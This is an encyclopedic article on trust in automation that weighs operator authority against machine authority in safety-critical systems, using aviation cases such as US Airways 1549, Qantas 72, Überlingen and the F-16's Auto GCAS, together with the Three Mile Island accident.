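# Trust in automation: whether to rely on the operator or the machine in safety-critical decisions

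## The choice between operator and machine

Trust in automation is a subject in engineering psychology, safety engineering and philosophy. It concerns when and how far people should rely on automatic systems in work where a mistake can kill, such as flying aircraft, treating patients, running nuclear plants, and driving trains and cars. In such work, an operator and a machine often share control of one process, and sometimes the operator's judgment of a danger conflicts with the machine's output. Someone has to decide beforehand which of the two will take precedence.

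A disagreement of this kind took place on 15 January 2009 above the Hudson River in New York. US Airways Flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people aboard, had struck a flock of geese soon after take-off and lost nearly all thrust in both engines, and the captain was gliding down to land on the water. The pilot's stick on an A320 controls the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft only through computers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the descent in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010). Below 100 feet the captain drew the stick steadily back to raise the nose and soften the touchdown, which pilots call the flare. In the last 50 feet he pulled it to its rear stop, but the computers passed on only part of his command.

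The A320's computers reduced the captain's stick command to prevent a stall. A wing loses much of its lift when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the "angle of attack", so the computers hold that angle below a maximum. The maximum for this aircraft at this weight was 17.5°, but it touched down at between 13° and 14°, leaving about 3.5° unused while the captain was asking for the full range. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), wrote in *Airbus SAS A320-214* that the protection "inhibited the flare". The NTSB also noted that the protection let the captain pull fully back with no risk of stalling. Everyone survived, though the rear fuselage broke and let in water. The investigators attributed the difficult flare and hard touchdown to the captain's low airspeed on the approach, which they attributed partly to stress and workload. They recommended teaching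 pilots that the computers could reduce their stick commands, since Airbus's courses had not covered this.

### Authority and its limits

An *operator* is the person who controls or supervises a system while it runs, such as a driver, an air traffic controller, a plant operator or the captain of Flight 1549. The *makers* are the people and organisations that specify, program, test and approve a machine before anyone uses it, including the manufacturer and the regulator. *Final authority* is the power to have one's decision carried out when operator and machine disagree. On Flight 1549, the computers had final authority over how far the nose could rise. An *override* is an action by which the operator or the machine cancels the other's decision.

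Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, describe different choices by Airbus and Boeing. Airbus uses *hard limits*: in the normal mode of the flight computers, no action on the stick will take the aircraft past the boundary. Boeing prefers *soft limits*, which resist the pilot but give way to unusual force on the controls. With a soft limit, according to Aviation Today (1999), warnings sound and light up near the threshold and the controls grow heavier, but a pilot about to hit a mountain can still pull more than 2.5 g (two and a half times the force of gravity), the limit on an Airbus.

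A hard limit holds only while the equipment behind it works. Airbus (2023) states that its protections survive any single system failure but that some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The wider industry has not settled on either hard or soft limits. *SE040*, on the aviation reference site SKYbrary, lists as completed a safety measure against loss of control under which new designs should protect against stalls and excessive bank "using hard or soft limits".

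### Four outcomes

When operator and machine disagree, either may be right and either may prevail. That gives four outcomes, shown here for a pilot who pulls back harder than the flight computer allows.

| | The operator prevails | The machine prevails |
|---|---|---|
| **The operator is right** | The pilot exceeds the limit and clears a ridge | The limit holds and the aircraft hits the ridge |
| **The machine is right** | The pilot exceeds the limit and stalls | The limit holds and the aircraft keeps flying |

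A rule about who has final authority trades one error, letting a mistaken operator override the machine, against another, letting the machine block an operator who is right. If the operator always prevails, the computer can't cause a crash by blocking a pull on the controls needed to clear a ridge, but every mistaken pull will take effect. If the machine always prevails, it will block justified pulls along with mistaken ones. A soft limit is a compromise that lets pilots override the machine with extra effort, which will deter some who are wrong but also some who are right.

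A little algebra shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, *a* the harm done when a mistaken operator prevails, and *b* the harm done when a mistaken machine prevails. Operator authority then costs *p* × *a* per disagreement on average, and machine authority costs (1 − *p*) × *b*. The machine should prevail if

*p* × *a* > (1 − *p*) × *b*.

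Suppose the machine is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with the operator. Machine authority then produces 10 errors and operator authority produces 90. Operator authority is still safer if a machine's error does more than nine times the harm of an operator's. A machine's overall reliability does not settle who should prevail, because only disagreements count here. A machine can be right 999 times in 1,000 overall and still be wrong in most of its disagreements if the operators are even more reliable.

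A rule can reduce both errors at once only if it uses further information about whether the operator or the machine is right in the case at hand, and the source of that information can also be wrong. The table is also a simplification, because the operator and the machine may both be mistaken, and some cases don't fit a single box even in hindsight. For example, the captain had good reason to want a softer touchdown, the computers were guarding against a real danger, and the NTSB did not declare either of them wrong.

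### Reliance, trust, misuse and disuse

An operator who has final authority may not use it. Whether he does depends on his *reliance* on the machine, meaning how far he acts on the assumption that it will perform as needed. Engineering psychologists explain reliance largely by trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the most useful definition here: trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose if the agent fails. The agent may be a person or a machine, though many philosophers dispute this and reserve the word "trust" for reliance that can be betrayed.

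Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. In their account, which borrows a framework from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and the intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent it. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Operators' behaviour alone therefore doesn't show how much they trust a machine, and a designer who raises their trust may not change their behaviour.

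The aim is to calibrate trust rather than increase it. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do in the conditions at hand; Lee and See call an excess overtrust and a shortfall distrust. They also require resolution, meaning that trust should rise and fall with the machine's capability. A pilot with the same middling confidence in an autopilot in clear air and in icing might be right on average but trust it too little in clear air and too much in icing.

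Poor calibration leads to two kinds of failure, which Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can result in failing to monitor it or in biased decisions. Disuse is relying on it too little, by neglecting it or switching it off. Lee and See give an example of each. When the automatic navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, took it as established that operators often misuse and disuse automation.

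Misuse and disuse matter to the question of authority because they change which cell of the table a case falls in. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* had final authority and could have steered by other means, but the machine's error still prevailed. Disuse has the opposite effect, since a machine that the operator has switched off cannot prevail even when it is right.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and according to Parasuraman and Riley they often occur because makers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a hazard arises on one occasion in 10,000, and an alarm catches it 99 times in 100 but also sounds on one safe occasion in every 100. Operators will then hear about a hundred false alarms for each true one, and will probably stop responding promptly. However, not every ignored alarm is a case of disuse. The pilots of Flight 1549 disregarded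 a stream of collision and terrain warnings because, as the FAA explains, they were overloaded and had no thrust to respond with.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term *abuse* for when designers and managers automate a task without properly considering the effect on human performance. The operator is then left with whatever the machine doesn't do, and misuse and disuse become more likely. On this account, much of what looks like operator error starts with decisions made by designers and managers.

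With a hard limit, the makers decide in advance how far the operator will rely on the machine. The operator cannot reject the limit, so there is no disuse, but he cannot correct it either.

### Why the choice comes first

Flight 1549 came down three and a half minutes after it hit the geese. In simulator flights for the NTSB, pilots could reach an airport only if they turned towards it immediately. In the one run that allowed 35 seconds to assess the damage and choose a course, the pilot did not reach an airport. Nobody in that position can weigh up whether the pilot or the computer should prevail. The people who write the program or the procedure have to decide that, often years earlier, for situations they can only imagine.

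Designers do not foresee every emergency. When US Airways Flight 1549 struck geese at about 2,800 feet in 2009 and came down in the Hudson River, the crew used a checklist for double engine failure that assumed an altitude above 20,000 feet, because airliners spend most of their time high up. They completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first part, but the instructions for landing on water were in the third. Airbus had also ranked the spoken warnings so that pilots would not hear too many at once, and had put terrain warnings above the low-speed warning. That ranking makes sense for most flights but was wrong for this one. Between 300 feet and the river, 15 terrain alerts sounded, though the captain already knew he was about to reach the surface. He had lost track of his speed, which was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest that leaves a proper margin above the stall, and the low-speed warning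 never sounded.

One departure from the checklist order turned out well. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, long before he would have reached that step. The NTSB found that the flight computers would otherwise have dropped out of their normal mode. Starting the unit early therefore also preserved the protection that later limited the effect of his control inputs.

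Choosing in advance whether to rely on the operator or the machine is difficult because the people making that choice have time to think but do not know the specific case. The operator knows more about the case when it arises, but has no time to think.

### Where opinion divides

There are four main positions on how to make the choice. The first is that the operator should have the last word, because someone on the spot can see things the designers did not foresee. The second is that the machine should be able to overrule the operator, because people under stress make fatal errors that a well-tested limit would prevent. The third is that authority should depend on the situation and pass to the machine when, for instance, the operator has no time to act. The fourth is that relying on a machine means trusting the people who specified, programmed and approved it, so the choice is between the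 operator and people who are not present.

The view that the choice depends on the situation has support within engineering. In *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argue that the usual claim that the human must have final authority is correct or not depending on context. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, argues for systems that take authority from a driver who has misread the situation. The emphasis on makers draws on complaints like that of the computer scientist Donald Norman. Greengard quotes him in *Making Automation Work* as saying that designers often "act on incomplete information" and fail to anticipate how people will use their systems.

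Much of the disagreement is about facts. One question is whether operators can tell when the machine is wrong. If they mostly cannot, giving them the final decision offers little protection. Another is whether anyone can show, before an accident, that a machine is reliable enough to overrule a competent person. This is hard to show because the value of *p* depends on rare events, for which there are few data. Part of the disagreement is philosophical. If trust in a machine is just well-founded reliance, evidence of reliability is enough to justify it, but if trust requires someone who could betray it, the makers' honesty and competence matter too.

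The choice also raises the question of who is responsible for the result. In *Human-centred automation for ATM* (air traffic management), Dekker recalls Charles Billings, a former NASA researcher, arguing that we will ultimately hold the human controller responsible, and that it is wrong to hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority. If Billings is right, it would be wrong to hold the captain of Flight 1549 fully responsible for the last 50 feet of his landing.

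## The case for giving the operator the last word

Aviation law already gives the pilot in command the last word on an aircraft. *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, a US rule in the online federal regulations (eCFR), states that this pilot "is directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to, the operation" of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the Federal Aviation Administration a written report if it asks for one. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, has a similar rule in Annex 2 to its founding convention.

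Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly to establish the pilot's authority over other people. The rule for US airlines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), gives the captain full authority "without limitation, over other crewmembers". It dates from 1964, long before airliners had computers between the stick and the control surfaces. None of these provisions requires that a pilot be able to override the aircraft's computers. The captain of Flight 1549 had final legal authority over the aircraft, but its computers kept him from raising the nose as far as he tried to.

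Supporters of operator authority say it should cover machines as well as people. A *Flight International* editorial on FlightGlobal treats the computer as a subordinate like the first officer: the captain delegates work to both, has to know what both should be doing, and corrects either when it goes wrong.

Boeing made the same idea a design principle. In the flight-deck philosophy its engineers published for the 777, the company's first fly-by-wire airliner, the pilot is the final authority for the operation of the aeroplane, and automation is a tool to aid the pilot, not replace him. This principle leads to soft limits, which the pilot can override. Boeing did not always follow it. On the 737 MAX, an automatic function repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots were pulling back to raise it.

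Charles Billings developed this position most fully in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a 1991 NASA report. He started from the premise that the pilot bears ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, and took it as an axiom that the human operator must be in command. For Billings, command requires the operator to take part in the process, which he can't do without information. The operator must also be able to monitor the automation, which has to behave predictably enough for him to notice a fault. Billings wanted the automation to monitor the operator as well, since people also fail. By this standard, a captain who has the authority to overrule the computers but doesn't know what they are doing is not in command.

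### Three premises

The argument for operator authority rests partly on the premise that no specification foresees every situation. A program follows instructions written for the conditions its makers imagined, and it keeps issuing commands when conditions differ. The engine-failure checklist on Flight 1549 shows how poorly even a careful plan can fit the actual situation. An operator may at least notice the mismatch. That does not guarantee a good response, but neither does a machine's record in foreseen conditions.

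Another premise is that the operator has evidence the machine lacks. A flight computer has only its sensor readings, so if those are false, its commands will be wrong too. A pilot can look out of the window, compare instruments that draw on separate sensors, or ask a colleague. But the machine can also have evidence the operator lacks. Many airliners do not show the pilots their angle of attack, which stall protection depends on.

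The remaining premise is the moral one that whoever answers for the outcome must be able to control it. Pilots' organisations closely link responsibility and control. *Who's the boss*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, describes the captain's "heady authority" as coming with a heavy load of responsibility and no chance of passing the buck. But this premise alone doesn't justify giving the pilot the last word. It condemns holding him responsible for what he cannot control, and one could satisfy it either by giving him more control or by holding him less responsible.

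### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet in clear, smooth air when its computers suddenly pushed the nose down. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, traces the accident to a fault in one measuring unit and a gap in the software that should have filtered the fault out.

The A330 has three units that supply airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, so that the flight computers can compare their readings and reject a bad one. The computers normally used the average of the angles of attack from units 1 and 2. If either angle differed sharply from the other two readings, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds, then returned to live data. If the false reading lasted more than a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.

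This worked for a single short spike and for a long one. It failed when a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first, at the moment the computers returned to live data. Unit 1 had begun to send false values, probably because its processor was attaching the value of one quantity to the label of another. In Airbus's reconstruction of the first pitch-down, unit 1 gave an angle of 50.6° and unit 2 gave 2.3°. The computers took the average:

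(50.6° + 2.3°) / 2 ≈ 26°.

If the angle had really been 26°, the aircraft would have been in serious danger of stalling, so the computers commanded the nose down. The stall protection moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft) by 4°, and at the same time a second function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added another 6°.

The captain had two minutes' warning that something was wrong, but he didn't know what. The autopilot had disconnected, and the crew were hearing warnings of both a stall and excessive speed. The captain's display was fluctuating, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments, which were steady. None of the many caution messages indicated a problem with the flight controls.

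When the nose dropped, the captain immediately pulled back on the stick, but it had no effect for about 1.8 seconds. Then the aircraft responded normally, and he returned it to its altitude after it had descended 690 feet. Less than three minutes later the computers commanded a second, weaker pitch-down, and the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds. By then the computers' internal checks had found enough discrepancies to switch the system to a reduced mode without stall protection. The captain flew by hand to Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 119 of the 315 people aboard were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

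The accident is good evidence for the premise about specifications. Airbus had put the design through peer review, a safety assessment, tests and simulations in 1991 and 1992, and none found the flaw. The accident also supports the premise about evidence, since the captain had stopped relying on the bad data while the computers were still using it.

The accident is weaker evidence that an override would have helped. The first pitch-down command lasted less than two seconds, and in that time it threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. If the captain's pull had taken effect at once, it might have softened the dive, but he could react only after the dive had started. The crew needed a warning that the flight controls were using false data and a procedure for dealing with it, which is the kind of information Billings asked for. Airbus issued a procedure after the accident and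 later redesigned the program.

According to the ATSB, the flaw had also caused a pitch-down only once in more than 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The certification guidance for the A330 allowed failures with "hazardous" effects up to 10⁻⁷ times per hour, so the aircraft met the standard even with the flaw. The investigators thought a worse outcome very unlikely, partly because below 500 feet the stall protection waits two seconds before acting, too long for such spikes to trigger it. To argue from Flight 72 against machine authority in general, one would also need to know how many stalls the same protection had prevented in those 28 million hours.

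### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

The best-known case of an operator who was right to doubt a machine comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for the Soviet Union's missile-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The usual explanation is that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors.

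Petrov explained his reasoning years later in interviews, including one with David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He knew the warning system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed a launch, although it would detect an incoming missile only some minutes after the satellites did. The system's program used neither his expectations about how a war would start nor his doubts about the system. He was still not sure, and later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

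Petrov's job was to assess the alarm and report it up a chain of command that ended with the Soviet leadership. He had no launch button, contrary to the popular account in which he saved the world by refusing to press it. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that nobody could have decided to use nuclear weapons based on a single system's data, because radar and other sources would have had to confirm the attack. Moscow had an interest in saying so, and it is hard to know how the leadership would have reacted to a warning that Petrov had endorsed. The record is also thin, consisting largely of recollections by Petrov and his former commander, General Yury Votintsev. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the duty log during the alarm.

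Petrov's decision is still a real example of a person using background knowledge that a program did not have. But his reasoning about numbers would also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with five missiles. People remember him because he turned out to be right, and a single success remembered for that reason is weak evidence of how often operators in his position judge correctly.

### One pilot in the cruise

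If people on the spot notice things that sensors miss, taking one pilot out of the cockpit should make flying somewhat less safe. Manufacturers had suggested that one pilot could fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other slept, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

The findings appear in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). eMCOs are "extended minimum-crew operations", the proposal for the cruise, and SiPOs are "single-pilot operations", which would go further. Researchers from the Dutch and German national aerospace centres reviewed the literature, interviewed people in the industry, ran a large survey and conducted two simulator experiments. They used an A320 simulator to study sleepiness, fatigue and boredom, and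 an A350 simulator to study normal flight and failures. The simulated shift lasted 150 minutes. They then compared a lone pilot with a crew of two across possible in-flight events, from a fuel leak to a hijacking.

The project found no instrument that could detect an unfit pilot as well as a fellow pilot can, especially when the pilot was only partly impaired. One simulation study suggested that a fellow pilot takes 90 seconds on average to notice that a pilot is unfit to fly, and can see sweating or illogical actions and ask about them. Sleep was also a problem, because a pilot can think poorly for up to 35 minutes after waking, while a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet leaves 15 to 30 seconds to put on an oxygen mask.

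The lone pilot also had nobody to check his decisions. In one A350 session, a pilot dealing with a medical emergency in the cabin chose the wrong diversion airport. The two pilots corrected the choice only after his colleague returned to the cockpit and they reviewed the decision together. Rutten and colleagues knew of no technical or procedural substitute for this kind of check.

Some results were more favorable to the proposal. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as without one, though the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The A320 experiment had few participants, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use. The conclusion is therefore only that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which leaves open whether better equipment could make one pilot enough.

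EASA has not approved single-pilot flying on large airliners. In January 2025, Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* reported that the agency was moving its decision on reduced crews back from 2027. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) later reported that EASA wants more research and new technology before it moves towards single-pilot flying. In a paper for ICAO, the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, doubts whether anyone could ever reduce the risks of a lone pilot to a tolerable level. The federation may be right, but its members' jobs are also at stake.

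The study only partly supports giving the operator the last word. It found that a human colleague catches things that present equipment does not. But one of those things was a pilot's mistake, and according to the report, people who check their own work are liable to miss their errors. This supports having two people in the cockpit, but it does not show that one pilot should be able to overrule the computers.

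### Human error and the failures nobody counts

The main objection to operator authority is that operators cause accidents themselves. Studies of aviation commonly find human error in 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. In a large survey of US road crashes, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration attributed the last failure before the crash to the driver in 94 per cent of cases, though it warned against reading this as the cause of the crash. Such figures make the operator look less reliable than the machine.

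Operators can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to skill. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai Boeing 737 bound for Tel Aviv diverted to Saudi Arabia after what the airline called an altercation on the flight deck. Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion* (2026) cites tracking data showing that the aircraft dropped more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds. Prosecutors are investigating, and it is too early to know who did what at the controls. According to the airline, off-duty crew travelling on the flight secured the aircraft, so people also helped resolve the incident.

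Defenders of the operator reply that accident counts leave out the failures that operators correct. Suppose, for example, that in a million flights, machines fail 1,000 times in ways that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. Pilots correct 990 of these failures and miss 10, and they cause another 30 crashes through their own mistakes. Investigators may well find pilot error in all 40 crashes, even though there would have been 1,000 without the pilots.

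The reply is logically sound, but its strength depends on how many failures operators correct, and there are few data on that. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), by Jon Holbrook and colleagues at NASA, uses reports from observers who ride in cockpits on ordinary flights. Pilots dealt with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 per cent of these flights. Most malfunctions are minor, however, and few would have ended in an accident if the pilots had done nothing, so the figure does not measure how many crashes pilots prevent.

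Pilots' accounts give some idea of how the correcting works. For *Trust but Verify*, Bhana (2010) surveyed 273 pilots at a major airline, all with experience of highly automated aircraft. Many said they deliberately distrusted the automation so that they would keep watching it. One treated it like a student pilot, and another assumed it would fail whenever it had to level off at a chosen altitude. Others read each mode change aloud so that their colleague would check it too, or switched to simpler modes that demanded more attention. About 85 per cent flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed.

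These respondents were describing their own good habits, and Bhana did not count the faults they caught. Some answers were less flattering. A senior pilot who assessed others wrote that most of those he flew with did not check the automation against basic instrument data, and he complained of "unwarranted trust". The *Flight International* editorial, though it argues for keeping the captain in charge, observes that most pilots will correct a first officer's mistake but few act as decisively when the computer makes one. If that is common, operators do not correct some of the automation failures they are given authority to catch.

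Accident records also omit the pilot errors that machines correct. If a pilot pulls back too far on the controls, but the flight computer keeps the aircraft below its stalling angle and the flight lands normally, the error doesn't appear in the accident record, just as a fault that a pilot corrects doesn't.

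## The case for letting the machine overrule the operator

The argument for machine authority rests on the operator's limits. Some dangers develop faster than a person can recognise them and respond. Some operators are confused or unconscious, and a few mean harm. Where engineers can define a danger precisely, such as a wing nearing its stalling angle, they can write a rule for it and test the rule on thousands of simulated cases. A computer will then apply the rule the same way every time. If the rule errs less often than people do in the same situation, and its errors do no more harm, letting people overrule it will lead to more deaths. This argument requires *p*, the share of disagreements in which the machine is right, to be high only for a narrow class of dangers.

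By a common convention in nuclear engineering, a plant's automatic safety systems must cope by themselves for about the first 30 minutes of an accident, so that nobody's life depends on how quickly the operators work out what has happened.

### How Airbus limits the pilot

Airbus calls the full set of rules in its flight computers "normal law". Three of its limits matter most here, and each works differently. The figures below are for the A320.

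The simplest limit is on load factor, which is the lift on the aircraft divided by its weight. In steady level flight the load factor is 1 g. When the pilot moves the stick back or forward, he commands a load factor, and the computers move the elevators to produce it. The stick's full travel covers a range from 2.5 g down to −1 g with the flaps in, and from 2 g down to 0 g with the flaps out. The pilot cannot command a load factor outside this range, so he cannot overstress the wings by pulling too hard.

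Angle of attack needs a more elaborate rule, because an aircraft can reach a dangerous angle at an ordinary load factor if it flies slowly enough. The protection works in stages:

1. Below a first threshold, the stick asks for a load factor as usual.
2. Past that threshold, the computers change the meaning of the stick, which now asks for an angle of attack. If the pilot lets go, the aircraft settles back at the threshold.
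3. If the angle keeps rising, the engines go to full thrust without the pilot touching the levers. This function is not available close to the ground.
4. With the stick fully back, the aircraft flies at its maximum permitted angle, which is a little below the stall, and goes no further.

Bank has a soft region inside a hard boundary. Up to 33°, the aircraft keeps whatever bank the pilot sets when he releases the stick. Beyond 33° he has to hold the stick over, and if he lets go the aircraft rolls back to 33°. At 67° it stops rolling altogether. That figure follows from the load limit, since an aircraft in a level turn at bank angle φ needs a load factor of

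*n* = 1 / cos φ,

and at 67° this comes to about 2.6 g. A steeper level turn would need more lift than the computers allow.

These limits also let a pilot who sees a hillside ahead pull the stick fully back at once and get close to the best climb the aircraft can manage. In an aircraft with soft limits, he has to pull to the edge of the stall and hold the aircraft there by feel while badly frightened.

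A frightened pilot can override a correct machine, as happened near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009. A Colgan Air turboprop had slowed too far on its approach, and the control column began to shake to warn of a stall. The captain wrongly pulled back. A stick pusher then pushed the column forward to lower the nose, and he pulled against that too. The aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. A hard limit on angle of attack would very probably have blocked his first pull.

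Accident statistics suggest that some kind of built-in protection helps, but they do not show that the pilot should be unable to override it. Airbus's figures show far fewer fatal losses of control on the newest generation of airliners, which have electronic flight controls and built-in protections, than on the previous one. But Airbus counts the Boeing 777 and 787 in the newest generation, and those have soft limits, which the pilot can override. The newer aircraft also differ from the older ones in many other ways, including their displays and engines.

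### A system that waits until the last moment

Nobody records the errors a machine quietly corrects, but this is less of a problem for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. When the system acts, it takes control from the pilot in a violent manoeuvre that everyone notices.

It addresses a common way for fighter pilots to die. A pilot may fly a working aircraft into the ground because he has lost his sense of which way is up, is staring at a target, or has passed out in a hard turn that drains blood from his brain. Fabara (2012) counts 34 such F-16 crashes in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. The Air Force Research Laboratory attributes about half of all F-16 losses to collisions with the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), from the same laboratory, gives 26 per cent of aircraft losses, perhaps because it counts different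 aircraft. Both accounts attribute 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to these collisions.

A warning is no use to an unconscious pilot, and older ground-proximity systems could only warn. Auto GCAS runs through the following steps many times a second:

1. It takes the aircraft's position from satellite navigation and looks up the terrain around the projected path in a stored digital map.
2. It calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. The recovery is always the same: roll the wings level, then pull up at about 5 g.
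3. It compares that path with the terrain, adding a margin for errors in the map and the position.
4. If the path clears the terrain, it does nothing. If the path only just clears it, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

So the system does not ask whether the aircraft is heading for the ground, which fighters often do on purpose. It asks whether the aircraft could still escape if the recovery started a moment later. A simplified calculation shows how late that can be. An aircraft diving at speed *V* and angle γ, and pulling up at *n* g, loses a height of roughly

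*h* = *V*²(1 − cos γ) / (*g*(*n* − 1)),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 250 metres per second, in a 30° dive with a 5 g pull, *h* is about 210 metres. The aircraft is meanwhile descending at 125 metres per second, so each second of extra caution would make the system step in 125 metres higher. Two or three seconds of caution would have it interrupting attack runs that the pilot had under control.

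The developers' first requirement was that the system do no harm, their second that it not impede the pilot, and only their third that it avoid the ground. They put not impeding the pilot ahead of avoiding the ground because pilots switch off systems that get in their way. Waiting until the last moment to intervene therefore also makes pilots less likely to disable the system. By that point almost any conscious pilot would already have pulled up, so when the pilot and the machine disagree, the machine is nearly always right.

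The US Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in September 2014. AFRL's programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it saved two pilots within four months, the first during a steep strafing attack, a fraction of a second before he would have hit the ground. The same magazine's *Fruits of Labor* describes a later case in which an allied pilot lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and the system rolled his aircraft upright and recovered it.

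Lockheed Martin's last total, from an old, undated post reproduced by Defence Blog, is ten pilots and nine F-16s saved. The company's product page, *Auto GCAS*, now says only that the system has saved "numerous pilots", and the true figure is probably above ten. Any such count depends on a judgment about what the pilot would have done without the system, but that judgment is fairly safe here because the system intervenes only when the pilot has almost no time left to act.

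Auto GCAS takes control without the pilot's approval, but Defence Blog notes that the pilot can override it. He therefore keeps final authority as long as he is able to use it.

### Two crews who overruled a machine that was right

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The two units exchange data by radio and, when a collision is close, coordinate their instructions so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

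A single controller in Zurich was handling traffic from two workstations while his colleague rested. Technicians had taken part of his conflict-warning equipment and his main telephone lines out of service for maintenance. He noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

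If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have missed each other. TCAS also had better information than the controller, whose radar picture was several seconds old and who did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS. But the German investigators found that the international and company instructions on what to do when TCAS and a controller conflict were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's own manual described the controller as the main safeguard and TCAS as an addition.

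A similar conflict had nearly killed several hundred people in Japan the year before. A controller confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one to descend. Its crew obeyed him despite a TCAS instruction to climb, while the other crew followed TCAS and also descended. In clear daylight, the pilots saw each other in time, and one plane dived hard under the other, injuring about 100 people. The Überlingen crews were flying at night, when pilots can see only another aircraft's lights and its height is hard to judge.

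After the Überlingen collision, the International Civil Aviation Organization made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction at once, even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The rule is justified by more than the machine's accuracy, because TCAS coordinates the instructions it gives to the two aircraft. A crew that departs from its instruction also spoils the other crew's escape, so even a pilot with good judgment does better to obey.

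The rule gives the machine precedence over the controller, but the pilots still fly the manoeuvre and could physically refuse. In 2009 Airbus introduced an option, first on the A380, that lets the autopilot fly the TCAS instruction, although the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot.

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, lasted hours. Pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to release steam. The reactor shut itself down within about eight seconds. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped.

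After two minutes the falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which forced water into the reactor. This was the right response to a leak. Less than three minutes later the operators switched off one pump and cut the flow from the other to a trickle. They did not find the open valve for more than two hours, by which time much of the core was uncovered. About half of the core melted. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate concluded that this would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on early in the accident.

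The operators had reasons for what they did. No instrument showed how much water was in the core, so they judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. That level was rising because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. They had learned in training to fear filling the tank completely, since they would then lose control of the pressure. The relief valve's light on the panel had gone out, which showed only that the control system had signalled the valve to close, but seemed to mean that it had closed. More than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes.

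Their mistake was also foreseeable. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, and operators cut back the emergency cooling for the same reason. That plant was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote memos urging the company to warn its customers, but no warning reached the crew at Three Mile Island.

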